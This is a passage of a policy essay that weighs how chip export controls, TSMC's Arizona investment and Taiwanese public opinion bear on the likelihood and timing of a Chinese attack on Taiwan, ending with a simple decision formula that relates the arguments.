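Beijing responded to chip controls with economic measures and to political events with military ones. December 2024 is less clear, because a large Chinese naval deployment came about a week after new controls but also just after Lai returned from a trip through Hawaii and Guam. Chinese military flights near Taiwan rose from about 380 in 2020 to about 3,000 in 2024, but a rise that long could have several causes. The table can't show what Chinese planners discuss in private, but it is evidence against the idea that controls have already pushed Beijing towards war.

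Hsiao's argument doesn't explain when China might attack. China has claimed Taiwan since 1949 and has not invaded, so the strength of its claim can't alone determine the timing. That also depends on military power, what China expects to lose and its alternatives to war. Chips could affect the timing of a war even if they had nothing to do with its purpose. The proposed foundry ban is also consistent with this view. It suggests that Beijing isn't planning to rely on TSMC's output, but it would also leave China with less to lose if TSMC stopped production.

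Taiwanese public opinion bears more directly than chips on China's legal conditions for using force. In polls by National Chengchi University in Taipei, fewer than one in ten people favour unification, now or later, and most prefer some form of the status quo. If Beijing ever decides that peaceful unification has become impossible, public opinion in Taiwan will probably have influenced that decision more than chips.

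### Whether factories in Arizona weaken the American commitment

Pham and Scholten, like many people in Taiwan, argue that the United States would lose less by abandoning Taiwan if it could make its own AI chips. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 percent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Taiwan's government has called a shift of that size impossible.

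Mainland media encourage the worry. People's Daily Online's *U.S. pressure threatens Taiwan's chip industry* (2026) presents TSMC's investments as the result of American pressure. An expert in Global Times predicted that Taiwan would go from a "high-tech island" to a "hollowed-out island". Beijing has an interest in persuading Taiwanese voters that Washington is using them, so these articles are weak evidence of whether Chinese leaders expect the American commitment to weaken.

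The US commitment to Taiwan is older than the chip industry's importance. The United States signed a defence treaty with Taipei in 1954. In March 1996 it sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan after Chinese missile tests, when TSMC was nine years old and well behind the leading chipmakers. Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities notes that the Trump administration's National Security Strategy stresses Taiwan's geostrategic importance. The island lies in the chain that separates China's coast from the open Pacific, and this location would still matter to Washington if every chip factory moved to the United States.

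Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, has the opposite worry, that TSMC's spending in Arizona will give Americans a larger economic interest in protecting the company, and with it Taiwan. He writes that the investment may come to look like "a large bribe" and that TSMC's factories in Taiwan can't justify an American intervention. He could be right that Americans with a stake in TSMC will lobby to protect it. But the Arizona factories will need engineers and new processes from Taiwan for years, so for now the investment ties the two countries together more than it separates them.

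Taiwanese people were already unsure about American help before most of the recent announcements. In a 2024 poll by the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a government-funded think tank in Taipei, 74 percent expected the United States to send supplies or weapons if China attacked, but only 52 percent expected it to send forces. David Feith, a former White House official, told a Taipei forum in June 2026 that Taiwan's part in the AI supply chain is irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. He also said he would be concerned if the island underinvested in asymmetric defence, meaning cheap weapons such as mines and drones (Fan (2026), in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). Such weapons seem a sounder basis for deterrence than Taiwan's share of the chip market, since mines would still work after the factories stopped.

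### Which arguments can hold together

Most of these arguments concern different parts of the same decision. In simplified form, Beijing would attack if

p × V + G − L > W

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of unification, G is the gain from slowing American AI, L is the total loss from a war, and W is the value of waiting. Nobody can put numbers on these, but the formula shows how the arguments relate to each other.

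Hsiao claims that the value Beijing places on taking Taiwan (V) is large and has little to do with chips. The silicon shield increases what Beijing would lose in a war (L). Both can be true, unless V is so large that no realistic loss would outweigh it. In that case export controls wouldn't matter either, because the shield wouldn't be deterring Beijing anyway. So someone who says Beijing ignores chips can't also argue that export controls make war more likely by reducing L.

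Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument is about G and is compatible with the testudo. It conflicts with the hope that threatening to disable TSMC's machines will deter China, because that threat works only against an invader who wants the chips they make, and a China that wanted to slow American AI would be glad to see the machines disabled.

Chip sales to China increase L and may also increase W, since China can wait if it has enough chips. They also help Chinese AI companies, and preventing that is the main reason for the controls. Supporters of sales and supporters of controls may therefore agree about deterrence but disagree about policy, because they differ on how much the American lead matters.

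Moving factories to the United States has the most mixed effect. It increases p if Washington becomes less willing to fight, as Pham and Scholten fear. It reduces G, because stopping Taiwan's factories would hurt American AI less. But until the new factories are ready, it can also reduce W for a leader who wants that gain and sees the opportunity disappearing. Faster construction would shorten this period. Large promises with distant dates, like those for most of TSMC's Arizona site, would do the least good, because Beijing would know that the opportunity will end but still have years to act on it.
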